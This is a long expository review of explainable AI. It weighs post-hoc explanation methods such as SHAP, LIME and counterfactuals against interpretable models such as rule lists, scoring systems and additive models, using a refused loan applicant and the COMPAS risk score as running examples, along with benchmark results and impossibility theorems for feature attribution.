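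Certification would catch a model that performs badly, however convincing its explanations, but it measures only average performance. If a certified model decides 95% of cases correctly, about 500 of every 10,000 applicants get the wrong decision, and the certificate doesn't show which ones. As Miller observed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), accuracy figures don't change from decision to decision, so they can't help anyone judge the case at hand. In lending, the bank also sees whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has the least evidence about the applicants most likely to complain.

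Afroogh and colleagues also want experts to verify individual outputs, which partly answers this. Verification works where an independent check exists, such as a biopsy. A human underwriter could reassess the loan application, but the applicant would then want the underwriter's reasons.

The comparison with drugs has problems. Cinà and colleagues note that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the operator has to understand how the machines can fail. They regard the choice between testing and explaining as a false one. Clinical trials are slow and expensive and often enroll unrepresentative patients, so it helps if an explanation exposes an implausible model before a trial begins. An example from Afroogh and colleagues supports this, although they use it against explanations. Doctors relied too heavily on sepsis prediction models because of the explanations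 that came with them, and the models were detecting patterns in hospital workflow instead of the disease. A model like that could pass a test in one hospital and fail in another where staff work differently.

Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that certification could cause bottlenecks, that experts have biases of their own, that powerful interests could capture the panels, and that people without access to certified experts could lose out. They still reject the compromise of having experts check post-hoc explanations, because they say an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation only gives authority to misinformation. This argument depends on their claim that no one can know that an explanation of a black box is faithful. If an explanation can be accurate on a narrow question, experts can check whether it is.

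### Changing the model instead

*The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, by Swamy, Frej and Käser, reaches a similar conclusion on more practical grounds. It argues that people who act on predictions need explanations that arrive within seconds, are accurate or come with a level of confidence, suggest what to do, make sense to non-specialists, and stay consistent across similar cases. Post-hoc explainers often take tens of minutes, seldom give a measure of confidence, and can produce different results with a different random seed.

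Faults like these are fixable in principle, so they are a weaker reason to abandon the whole approach than a logical contradiction would be. Swamy and colleagues prefer neural networks that are interpretable by design, including one that selects a few inputs for each case and uses only those. They concede that their designs do not always meet all five needs either. In a breast cancer example, the network's explanations referred to features of cell nuclei, so nobody could act on them.

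Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, doubts that a simple readable model can replace a large language model, and proposes putting a readable layer in charge of it. This layer is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, which experts draw up in advance. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract the claimant's employment, income, residency and contribution record, and the network would work out eligibility. A claimant could then dispute a particular link in the diagram, whereas Leonelli argues that disputing a SHAP explanation means disputing only an approximation of the model. That argument would not apply to a counterfactual checked by running the model. Leonelli treats the translation from ordinary language into the network's variables as an unsolved problem, and an error there could be as hard to trace as an error in any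 other black box.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller would keep the model but change the information people get from it. He imagines two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster gives an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that explainable AI currently works like Bluster, which leaves people either following its recommendation blindly or ignoring it. His alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, would work like Prudence.

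His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent colour change). The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) extends the idea to ranked hypotheses with supporting and attacking arguments, any of which a person could contest.

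Miller intends evaluative AI for fairly important decisions where an accountable person has time to think. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale, which would include most automated lending. He does not want to abandon explanation altogether, because he expects feature attribution to supply some of the evidence. If the model is a black box, that evidence is a post-hoc explanation. Afroogh and colleagues list evaluative AI among their alternatives, but their doubts about faithfulness apply to it too.

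Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared the approaches by asking 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw no prediction, but got evidence for and against all three prices. The weight of each piece of evidence was:

log [ P(feature, given this price class) / P(feature, given the other classes) ]

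If 60% of high-priced houses and 20% of the others had a fireplace, a fireplace would count towards "high" with a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. A negative weight counts against "high".

When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction agreed with it 74% of the time, and people who saw evidence for every price agreed with it 53% of the time. When it was right, the prediction group disagreed with it 18% of the time and the evidence group 24%. The evidence group also did slightly better on a score that rewards people for being confident only when they are right. But Le and colleagues had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. If the same rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people who saw its predictions would be right at least 74% of the time, and people who saw only evidence at most 73%. The evidence also misled participants about one house,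 pointing strongly to "medium" when the correct answer was "high". And because the evidence came from a simple probability model, the experiment did not test whether evidence from a black box would be faithful.

A later experiment found no gain in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people without AI. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as the unaided group, but averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for people who got a bare recommendation. Benk and Miller call the lower standard a hidden bias, but it isn't necessarily worse, because the unaided group was very cautious and overall accuracy did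 not differ. It would matter most where a false positive is much worse than a miss, as when a forensic analyst uses AI to identify a suspect.

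## The case for models that need no separate explanation

If the bank used a model that people could read, the refused applicant would not need a separate procedure to explain her refusal. With the short decision tree that caps debts at half of annual income, she could see that her £20,000 of debt is £5,000 over her limit, and that she would qualify if she paid off the excess or earned £40,000. She could also check whether the bank has her figures right. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that organisations should use interpretable models for decisions like this instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

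Her main worry, which Afroogh and colleagues share, is that an explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing. An explanation model that always agrees with the black box may still be unfaithful, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the linear model could have depended on race even if COMPAS never used it.

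Black boxes also make it hard for people to combine a score with what they know and to catch errors in the data behind it. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score omits it. The score uses more than 130 answers. If staff mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant who can't follow the calculation is unlikely to find it.

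People might accept these drawbacks if complex models were much more accurate. DARPA's call for proposals included a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rises, but Rudin points out that the chart had no units and no data behind it. She argues that when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as income, age or blood pressure, the difference in accuracy between complex and simple models is often negligible.

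### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a person decides the case. Rudin gives this one for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
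4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.005, a rule earns its place only if it removes at least half a percentage point of error. Older algorithms add conditions one at a time and can end up with 200 where five would do. CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of the possible lists without testing them, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

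A scoring system adds up small whole numbers. One of Rudin's examples predicts arrest within three years of release from five items. A person gets a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or over. The total corresponds to a risk, which follows the formula 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)):

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
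| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests scores 2, or 3 if either arrest was for breaking a local ordinance. Doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand, but an algorithm chose both the items and the points in this one from data.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, compared rule lists produced by CORELS with COMPAS on the Florida data. Across ten test samples, the rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS averaged 66.0%. This difference is much smaller than the standard deviation between samples, which was nearly two percentage points.

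This is good evidence that COMPAS's secrecy and its 130 questions did not give the courts more accurate predictions. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks that people could understand it if its owner published it. She also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about as well as interpretable ones.

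### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The curves can bend, so the risk of re-arrest can fall with age and then level off, which a straight line can't represent. Many versions also include terms for pairs of inputs. If the bank used one, the applicant's score might look like this:

0.50 (baseline) + 0.20 (income) − 0.10 (debt) − 0.30 (income and debt together) = 0.30

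SHAP split that −0.30 between income and debt. Here the combination has its own term, so she can see that she was refused the loan because of it. Without it, she would have scored 0.60. No one needs to check whether the numbers are faithful, because the model produces the score by adding them up.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an interpretable additive model, which won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

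### The argument from many good models

Rudin also has a theory of why simple models do so well. It starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in 2001: for many datasets, very different models are about equally accurate. The Rashomon set contains every model f, within some broad class, that satisfies

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

where ε is a small margin that the analyst chooses. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) works out the formal argument that a large set will contain a simple model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains the reasoning roughly as follows:

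1. Outcomes are partly down to chance. Of two borrowers with identical applications, one may lose her job and default.
2. Complex models fit these accidents and then do badly on new cases. Analysts therefore turn to simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.
3. A large set of good models contains whole neighbourhoods of similar models.
4. Simple models can closely approximate complex ones, so a big enough neighbourhood probably contains a simple model, which is then nearly as accurate as the best.

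The first and last steps are assumptions about the data. Chance clearly matters for loans and re-arrest, but not for recognising objects in photographs, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. The last step fails if the outcome depends on many inputs in combination and no short formula approximates it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that the step generally holds for tabular data, where a single decision tree about five levels deep can often match boosted trees, which add up many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

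Even if both assumptions hold, the argument only makes it likely that a simple, accurate model exists. Finding it can be very hard, as Rudin acknowledges. The result also depends on ε, because a bank that treats a one-point loss of accuracy as negligible will have a wider choice of simple models than one that doesn't. Equally accurate models can also give the same person different decisions, which may matter if she appeals.

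*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several different kinds of model as a quick check. If they perform about equally well, the set of good models is probably large. But if one of them is already simple, as logistic regression often is, the bank can use it and doesn't need the theory.

### The cost in accuracy

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. One was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a popular additive model with pair terms. The scores here are for datasets related to lending, employment and medicine. Each score is the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome, such as a default, above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

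| Data | Logistic regression | Additive model (EBM) | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (FICO's data) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Small credit dataset (1,000 cases) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Job changes by data scientists | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.804 | 0.805 |
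| Diabetes patients in US hospitals | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 0.672 |

The additive model trails the best model by between 0.002 and 0.009. On FICO's data, the best model would correctly rank about two more pairs in every thousand than the additive model. Logistic regression trails by much more, up to 0.043, so the gap depends heavily on which readable model the bank picks. These scores come from blends of several trained versions, and a single additive model that someone could read might do slightly worse.

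The loss of accuracy from using an EBM is not always small. On data about employees' access rights at Amazon, the EBM scored 0.842 and the best model 0.883. On measurements of noise from aircraft wings, the EBM's typical error was 1.94, against 1.07 for the best model. Rudin's theory would predict the gap on wing noise, since physical measurements involve little chance. The Amazon gap is harder for her theory to explain, because it concerns an administrative decision.

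In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new additive model on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They also removed whole regions of cases from the training data and tested the model on those regions, as if a bank had started lending to a new kind of customer. On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model's performance fell less than LightGBM's. The median advantage was 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The mean was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of it. These results are encouraging, but an algorithm chose which regions to remove, and a recession might change the data in other ways.

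Since 2025, pretrained models for tables, which learn from artificial data before they see a customer's data, have overtaken boosted trees. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its own model, measures how much performance would improve, on average, if a given model were replaced by the best one for each TabArena dataset. The gain is 4.8% for the strongest version of TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% for LightGBM. The report's leaderboards include no additive model. If pretrained models also outperform boosted trees on credit data, choosing a readable model now means giving up more performance than it did in 2025. Rudin's theory predicts only small gains on credit data, because chance limits how well any model can do, but an average over 51 datasets can't show whether that prediction is right.

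Tests on fixed datasets may also understate the value of a readable model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team gained far more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

### Readable in principle

An additive model with 20 inputs has 20 curves and up to 190 pair terms. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms of models like the EBM are so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike restricts each pair term to one simple hill-like shape. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms, and approached the accuracy of those with them. So the EBM's scores may overstate how accurate a model can be if people are to understand it. Dimitriadis and colleagues also found that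 some of their model's curves bend sharply where no data support the bends.

Rule lists have a similar problem. Suppose a 30-year-old man has five prior offences. The Florida list checks whether he is aged 18 to 20, then whether he is aged 21 to 23 with two or three offences, then whether he has more than three offences. Only the last condition holds, so the list predicts arrest. His age is irrelevant, because everyone with more than three offences gets that prediction. This is easy to see with three rules but not with fifty. *No silver bullet* argues that people can't reliably find such minimal reasons by inspection, even in models that count as interpretable, and that software should compute them. For decision trees and rule lists, software can do so quickly and exactly. The result is still a separate explanation, but it is guaranteed to be correct. Only experiments can show whether people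 make better decisions with readable models.

A model can also be easy to read while its inputs stand in for something else. The Florida rules don't mention race, yet CORELS, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black people than for white people. Prior offences may partly reflect where police make arrests, and nobody can learn that from the rules. The rules do show that the model treats young men differently from young women, which a defence lawyer could challenge. But finding hidden proxies requires comparing errors between groups, which works equally well on a black box.

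### Images and language

Rudin hoped to extend her approach to images. She describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. It chooses a label by adding up the weighted similarities. Such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The similarities determine the label, but a deep network calculates them, so a birdwatcher can see that the network matched two heads without learning why.

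Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept that large language models have no known interpretable form and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Leonelli objects that Rudin's advice to use interpretable models assumed a free choice of model. That choice doesn't exist when the task is to read a claimant's letter, but a bank that uses a language model to score twenty figures on a form could use an interpretable model instead.

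### A comparison that would settle it

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This conflicts with Rudin's position less than it seems to, because the stricter of her two policy proposals would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether, and by how much, black boxes outperform interpretable models in each application.

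A lender could compare a scoring system, an additive model with a strict limit on its terms, boosted trees and a current pretrained model by training them all on past applications and testing them on later ones. TabArena splits its data randomly, so it doesn't test how well models predict later cases. Prior Labs reports that conventional neural networks still do best on data split by time, although TabPFN-3.5 matches them on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. The lender should count defaults and refusals for each group of customers at the cut-off it actually uses. It would also need to lend to some people it normally refuses, to learn whether they repay.

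An employer would need to test predictions against how well people did the job, not against recruiters' past choices, and so would have to hire some candidates whom the models would reject. In medicine, the best test would be a trial that compares patients' health when doctors use each model, since doctors may catch more errors in a model they can read. Rudin's weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were, which would routinely produce some of this evidence.

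## The case for keeping post-hoc explanation and repairing it

Some organisations will compare a black box with interpretable models and find the black box clearly more accurate. A bank in this position still has to give the woman it turned down some explanation of the decision. Two groups of researchers therefore want to keep post-hoc explanation. Reformers think the methods disappoint because researchers built them before deciding what they were for, and they expect that defining the problems better will lead to better methods. Pragmatists think some existing explanations, though partial, already work well enough for particular purposes.

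### Stating the problem first

Moshkovitz and colleagues describe four challenges: definitions, properties, evaluation and application. Anyone who proposes a method should define what it explains, to whom and why, and state which properties the explanation needs. Faithfulness is usually one of them. An auditor may also need explanations that stay stable when the inputs change slightly, while an engineer may care more about speed.

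Evaluation should then connect mathematical tests to what people do. Developers often assume that shorter or more stable explanations are better, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want them to check this for each task. If shorter explanations don't help applicants spot errors in their files, a bank has no reason to score explanations on length. Explanations are also hard to apply, because they are often no use to someone who lacks the power to act on them. A doctor who learns that a model breaks a safety rule, for example, may have no way to change it, though an engineer could retrain it. In the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work.

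The same group offers a checklist for papers, and one item is whether any experiment could refute the main claim. Many papers would do badly on it. In a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues, one paper in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone.

Some researchers might object that current methods are too flawed to build a theory on. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about old ones. They answer those who expect foundations to emerge from practice by pointing out that deep learning had a clear measure of progress. Their answer to the objection that quick methods can help people now is weaker. They say careful foundations may bring larger and more lasting gains, but give no example from explainable AI. An engineer who gets a hint from LIME can test it by fixing the model, without first settling what an explanation is.

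### Rival plans for repair

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) want developers to start by finding out what users need to know and writing it down as a formal problem. Developers would then design a method to solve that problem, analyse the method mathematically and test it on data where they know the right answer. They would improve qualities such as stability only after these steps.

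They suggest one formal requirement to start with:

e_j indicates importance ⇒ x_j and y are statistically associated

Here x_j is an input, e_j is the importance the method gives it, and y is the outcome the model predicts, such as default. LIME, SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals can all break this rule. Interpretable models can too, because even a simple formula may use an input unrelated to the outcome to correct another input. Switching to an interpretable model therefore doesn't solve the problem, although people can at least see how the model uses the input.

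This work has produced some repaired methods. One, Pattern, measures how each input, taken alone, varies with the output of a linear model. It correctly gives the unrelated inputs in Haufe and colleagues' examples a score of zero, and later versions handle nonlinear models. To test such methods, researchers have added artificial lesions to real brain scans, so they know which parts of the image matter.

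Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat explanations as statistics that reduce a complicated model to a few numbers, much as an average reduces thousands of incomes to one. They argue that such numbers are useful only if it is clear what question they answer. Counterfactuals meet this condition because they show what would have to change for the decision to change. Most feature attributions do not, because they are all supposed to show which inputs matter, but their results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

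There are two main ways to show that a formula captures an everyday idea. Separate definitions may turn out to be equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. Or someone may list the properties that any definition must have and prove that only one formula has them. Lundberg and Lee used the second method in their theorem about SHAP, but it will persuade only people who accept their list of properties.

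People misinterpret even clear statistics. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, but scientists often mistake it for the probability that there is no effect. Bordt and colleagues therefore expect most explanations, except counterfactuals, to help mainly experts. They would also measure properties such as fairness directly instead of inferring them from explanations.

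*Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) proposes the most ambitious plan. Karimi argues that the correct explanation researchers say they lack does exist, in the true causal model, a set of equations that describes how some variables produce others. The paper lists six questions people ask about data, models and decisions. According to its two theorems, someone who knew the true causal model could answer all six, and anyone with a different model would get at least one wrong.

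These theorems establish less than they seem to. Karimi defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. The second theorem follows almost immediately from this definition and assumption. Karimi presents the true model as an ideal to approximate, and concedes that finding it may be as hard as the original problem. Several causal models can fit the same data, and telling them apart may take experiments. Karimi also accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies.

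The four programmes differ most clearly over counterfactuals:

| Programme | What the field lacks | View of counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Stated goals and matching tests | Precise goal, but useless if the person can't make the change |
| Haufe and colleagues | Formal problems and a standard of correctness | May name inputs unrelated to the outcome |
| Bordt and colleagues | Clear questions for the numbers to answer | Answer a clear question about one case |
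| Karimi | A causal model | Need causal knowledge to guide action |

Much of this disagreement is about whether an explanation should describe the model or the world. It can be true that a bank's model would have approved an applicant with a higher income, even if a higher income would not make the applicant more likely to repay. Knowing how the model behaves is enough for someone who wants the loan, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how it would affect the patient.

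The programmes also differ over testing. Haufe and colleagues want benchmarks with known answers. Bordt and colleagues doubt that a benchmark can establish what a number means, and point out that nobody would run one to decide whether the mean or the median is the better summary. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Haufe and colleagues would define the question first and use the benchmark only to check whether a method answers it.

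### Partial explanations with a purpose

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues made a pragmatic case for counterfactuals, starting from the reasons people have for their beliefs. Suppose a man trusts a colleague only because she is a Capricorn. Her star sign explains his trust, because he would not trust her if she had a different one, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. A counterfactual can likewise explain a model's score without anyone knowing what causes people to default.

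This conflicts with Karimi's demand for a causal model. Wachter and colleagues call detailed causal models unnecessary, partly because an applicant can use a counterfactual to check the bank's data. If the bank says that £45,000 would have been enough and she already earns £46,000, she knows to look for the error in her recorded income. Changing one input and holding the others fixed makes sense for this check, because a clerk who mistypes her income does not also change her recorded debts. It makes less sense as advice for her next application, because if she takes a better-paid job in a more expensive city, her debts may rise too and the bank may refuse her again.

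One of Wachter and colleagues' own examples shows this limit. They trained a network to score women's risk of diabetes from eight facts. For one woman, the counterfactual was that a serum insulin level of 154.3 would have given her a score of 0.51. This describes the network, but she can't learn from it whether changing her insulin level would protect her from diabetes. They accept that causal models may be useful to doctors choosing a treatment.

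LIME needs a different defence, because it replaces the model with a formula that works differently and sometimes gives different answers. Critics conclude that it offers a rationalisation instead of real understanding. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, because scientists learn from inaccurate models all the time. One is the ideal gas law:

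PV = nRT

The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to the amount of gas. It assumes that molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No real molecules are like that, but the law still helps people understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Fleisher argues that LIME simplifies in a similar way. People can follow its linear formula and can see from a zero that an input made no important difference.

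The comparison shows that an inaccurate model can teach people something true, but not that any particular LIME explanation does. Engineers know roughly when the gas law fails, whereas a loan applicant does not know how far off LIME's formula can be in her case. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) suggests that leaving out a detail matters if it changes what someone would need to do to get a different result. For example, an engineer who ignored the attraction between molecules when it mattered might wrongly conclude that cooling a gas would have prevented an explosion. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) also wants to separate acceptable simplifications from deceptive explanations.

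Fleisher sets a stricter standard when an organisation has to justify a decision. If the bank says it refused the applicant because her income was too low, her low income must really have caused the refusal. An approximation that helps an engineer understand the model may therefore be unfit to justify the decision to the applicant.

### The comparison with people

Human loan officers can be hard to understand too, and the reasons they give may not be the ones behind their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions often lack transparency. They worry that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent humans can be.

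In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to the premises that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, demanding more transparency from AI is a mistake. Hill rejects the argument. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. A bank can easily rerun its model with a different income, which it can't do with a loan officer's judgment, so it's reasonable to ask the bank to reveal more about the model. One model may also decide every application, so a single fault can harm far more people than one officer's prejudice. The comparison with people is a good argument against banning every AI system that nobody can fully explain, since few human decisions would meet that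 standard, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation method works.

### Evidence from debugging

The best evidence for post-hoc explanations comes from people who used them to find faults. Haufe and colleagues, who are critical of current methods, cite a case in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used such explanations to help discover that an image classifier relied on a watermark, which nobody had planted as a test. In a more famous case, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. This is weaker evidence, because they had chosen the training photographs to produce that fault.

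Counterfactuals also showed that the law-school network used race. Wachter and colleagues give results for five students, two of them Black. With their preferred measure of distance, the smallest change that would give either Black student an average predicted grade included changing the student's race to white. They expected some bias because models trained on these data were known to show it, but anyone with access to the network could confirm the result by running it.

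Faults that nobody suspects are harder to find. Bordt and colleagues say it is a mistake to assume that explanations reliably reveal spurious correlations, such as the one between snow and wolves. They cite a 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, whose title says that post-hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Published successes also don't show how often engineers looked for faults and missed them. Still, these methods suit debugging because engineers can check the faults they find. They can remove the watermark and see whether the predictions change, so the explanation only has to show them where to look.

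### What practitioners report

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents said explanations had helped significantly, 11 said they had helped moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all. Nine other people had used only interpretable models, and seven of them reported significant help and two moderate help. These results look better for interpretable models, but nine people are too few to establish a difference.

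People can be satisfied with explanations that are wrong. Of the 34 studies, 15 checked whether explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge. But an expert may be reassured by an explanation that lists the inputs they expected, even if the model didn't use them. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues as evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse.

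That study makes the 26 respondents' satisfaction weak evidence, though it doesn't show that they were mistaken. It also poses a problem for Bordt and colleagues, because the people who misread the tools were data scientists, the kind of experts they expect to benefit. A count of the faults that respondents found through explanations and then confirmed would have been much stronger evidence.

### What would make a reformer give up

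Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for claims that an experiment could refute, but they don't say what result would refute their own view that better foundations will make explanations more useful. Unless they specify such a result, a reformer could blame every failure on a badly stated problem.

Part of the answer, for Hullman and her co-authors, is to calculate how much anyone could gain from the details of individual cases before testing an explanation. Suppose underwriters would be right 80% of the time if they treated every applicant alike, and an ideal decision-maker with all the details would be right 82% of the time. The details are then worth at most two percentage points, so we would learn little about explanations from an experiment that found no benefit. But if the ideal decision-maker would be right 95% of the time, and underwriters who saw the model's predictions were right 88% of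 the time, the underwriters could still gain up to seven points. The researchers would also check that the details add something to what the underwriters already know.

Reformers could choose several tasks where people's performance has plenty of room to improve, and give a random half of the participants explanations that meet the reformers' own standards. If large trials like this kept finding no benefit, it would be hard to keep blaming the failures on badly stated problems. For debugging, researchers could hide various faults in models and compare engineers who get explanations with engineers who get only error rates for different groups. If explanations didn't help there, it would especially weaken the case for keeping them, because post-hoc explanations have their best record in debugging.

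Such results would not count against every use of explanations. Even if explanations never helped an underwriter, a counterfactual could still help a refused applicant discover that the bank has the wrong figure for her income. Karimi's programme depends on finding the right causal model, and researchers may never know whether they have found it if they can't run the experiments needed to choose between rival models.

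## What an explanation of one decision can reveal mathematically

Trials with underwriters and engineers can show whether explanations help people, while mathematics can show whether an explanation of one decision contains any reliable information about the model. Suppose the refused applicant learns that her income added 0.05 to her score, and wants to know what would happen if she earned more or whether the bank treats similar people in the same way. Two groups of researchers have proved that several popular kinds of explanation can't settle such questions if the model may be complex. Both groups also found ways around the problem.

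### SHAP and random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether people can use feature attributions to work out how a model behaves near one case. For example, would the applicant's score rise or fall if she earned slightly more? Their main result covers every attribution method with two properties:

- A complete method gives the inputs numbers that add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score.
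- A linear method respects simple sums. If a model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the number it would get if its contribution were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope for each input along a straight path from a reference case to the applicant, then multiplies that average by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value for that input.

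A bank model that uses only income shows why completeness causes trouble. SHAP gives income the whole gap between her score and the average, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Two such models can both give her 0.3, even if one model's score rises from 0.27 to 0.33 as income goes from £27,000 to £33,000 and the other's falls from 0.33 to 0.27. Both can also have an average of 0.5, because the scores of much richer and poorer customers can make up any difference. Income then gets −0.2 in both models, so she can't tell from this number whether a pay rise would help her.

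Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist if the model can be moderately complex. For any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model behaves that way and gives the input that number. The model needs only a few straight pieces, so ordinary neural networks can represent it. The result limits every rule for guessing "rises" or "falls" from the attribution:

(chance of being right about the worst-case rising model) + (chance of being right about the worst-case falling model) ≤ 1

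Tossing a coin already achieves 1, with one half for each.

A bank's model may be far from the worst case, so they also looked at typical performance. For one family of simple curves, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and compared the true effect with the effect predicted from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better in some of the tests on tables, but no method did well on images.

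These networks were trained in the ordinary way, so they are better evidence about practice than the theorem is. But the networks for tables were small, and the tests used SHAP for a purpose it isn't designed for. SHAP compares the applicant with the average customer, while the tests were about small changes to her own figures. People do make this mistake, though. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that rules on who could enrol had no effect on survival.

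### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model doesn't have to guess. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one input ever moves the score by at least ε. The auditor tries n random values of that input within a range of width δ. If the score can't change by more than L per unit of input, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the auditor will detect such an effect with probability

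1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

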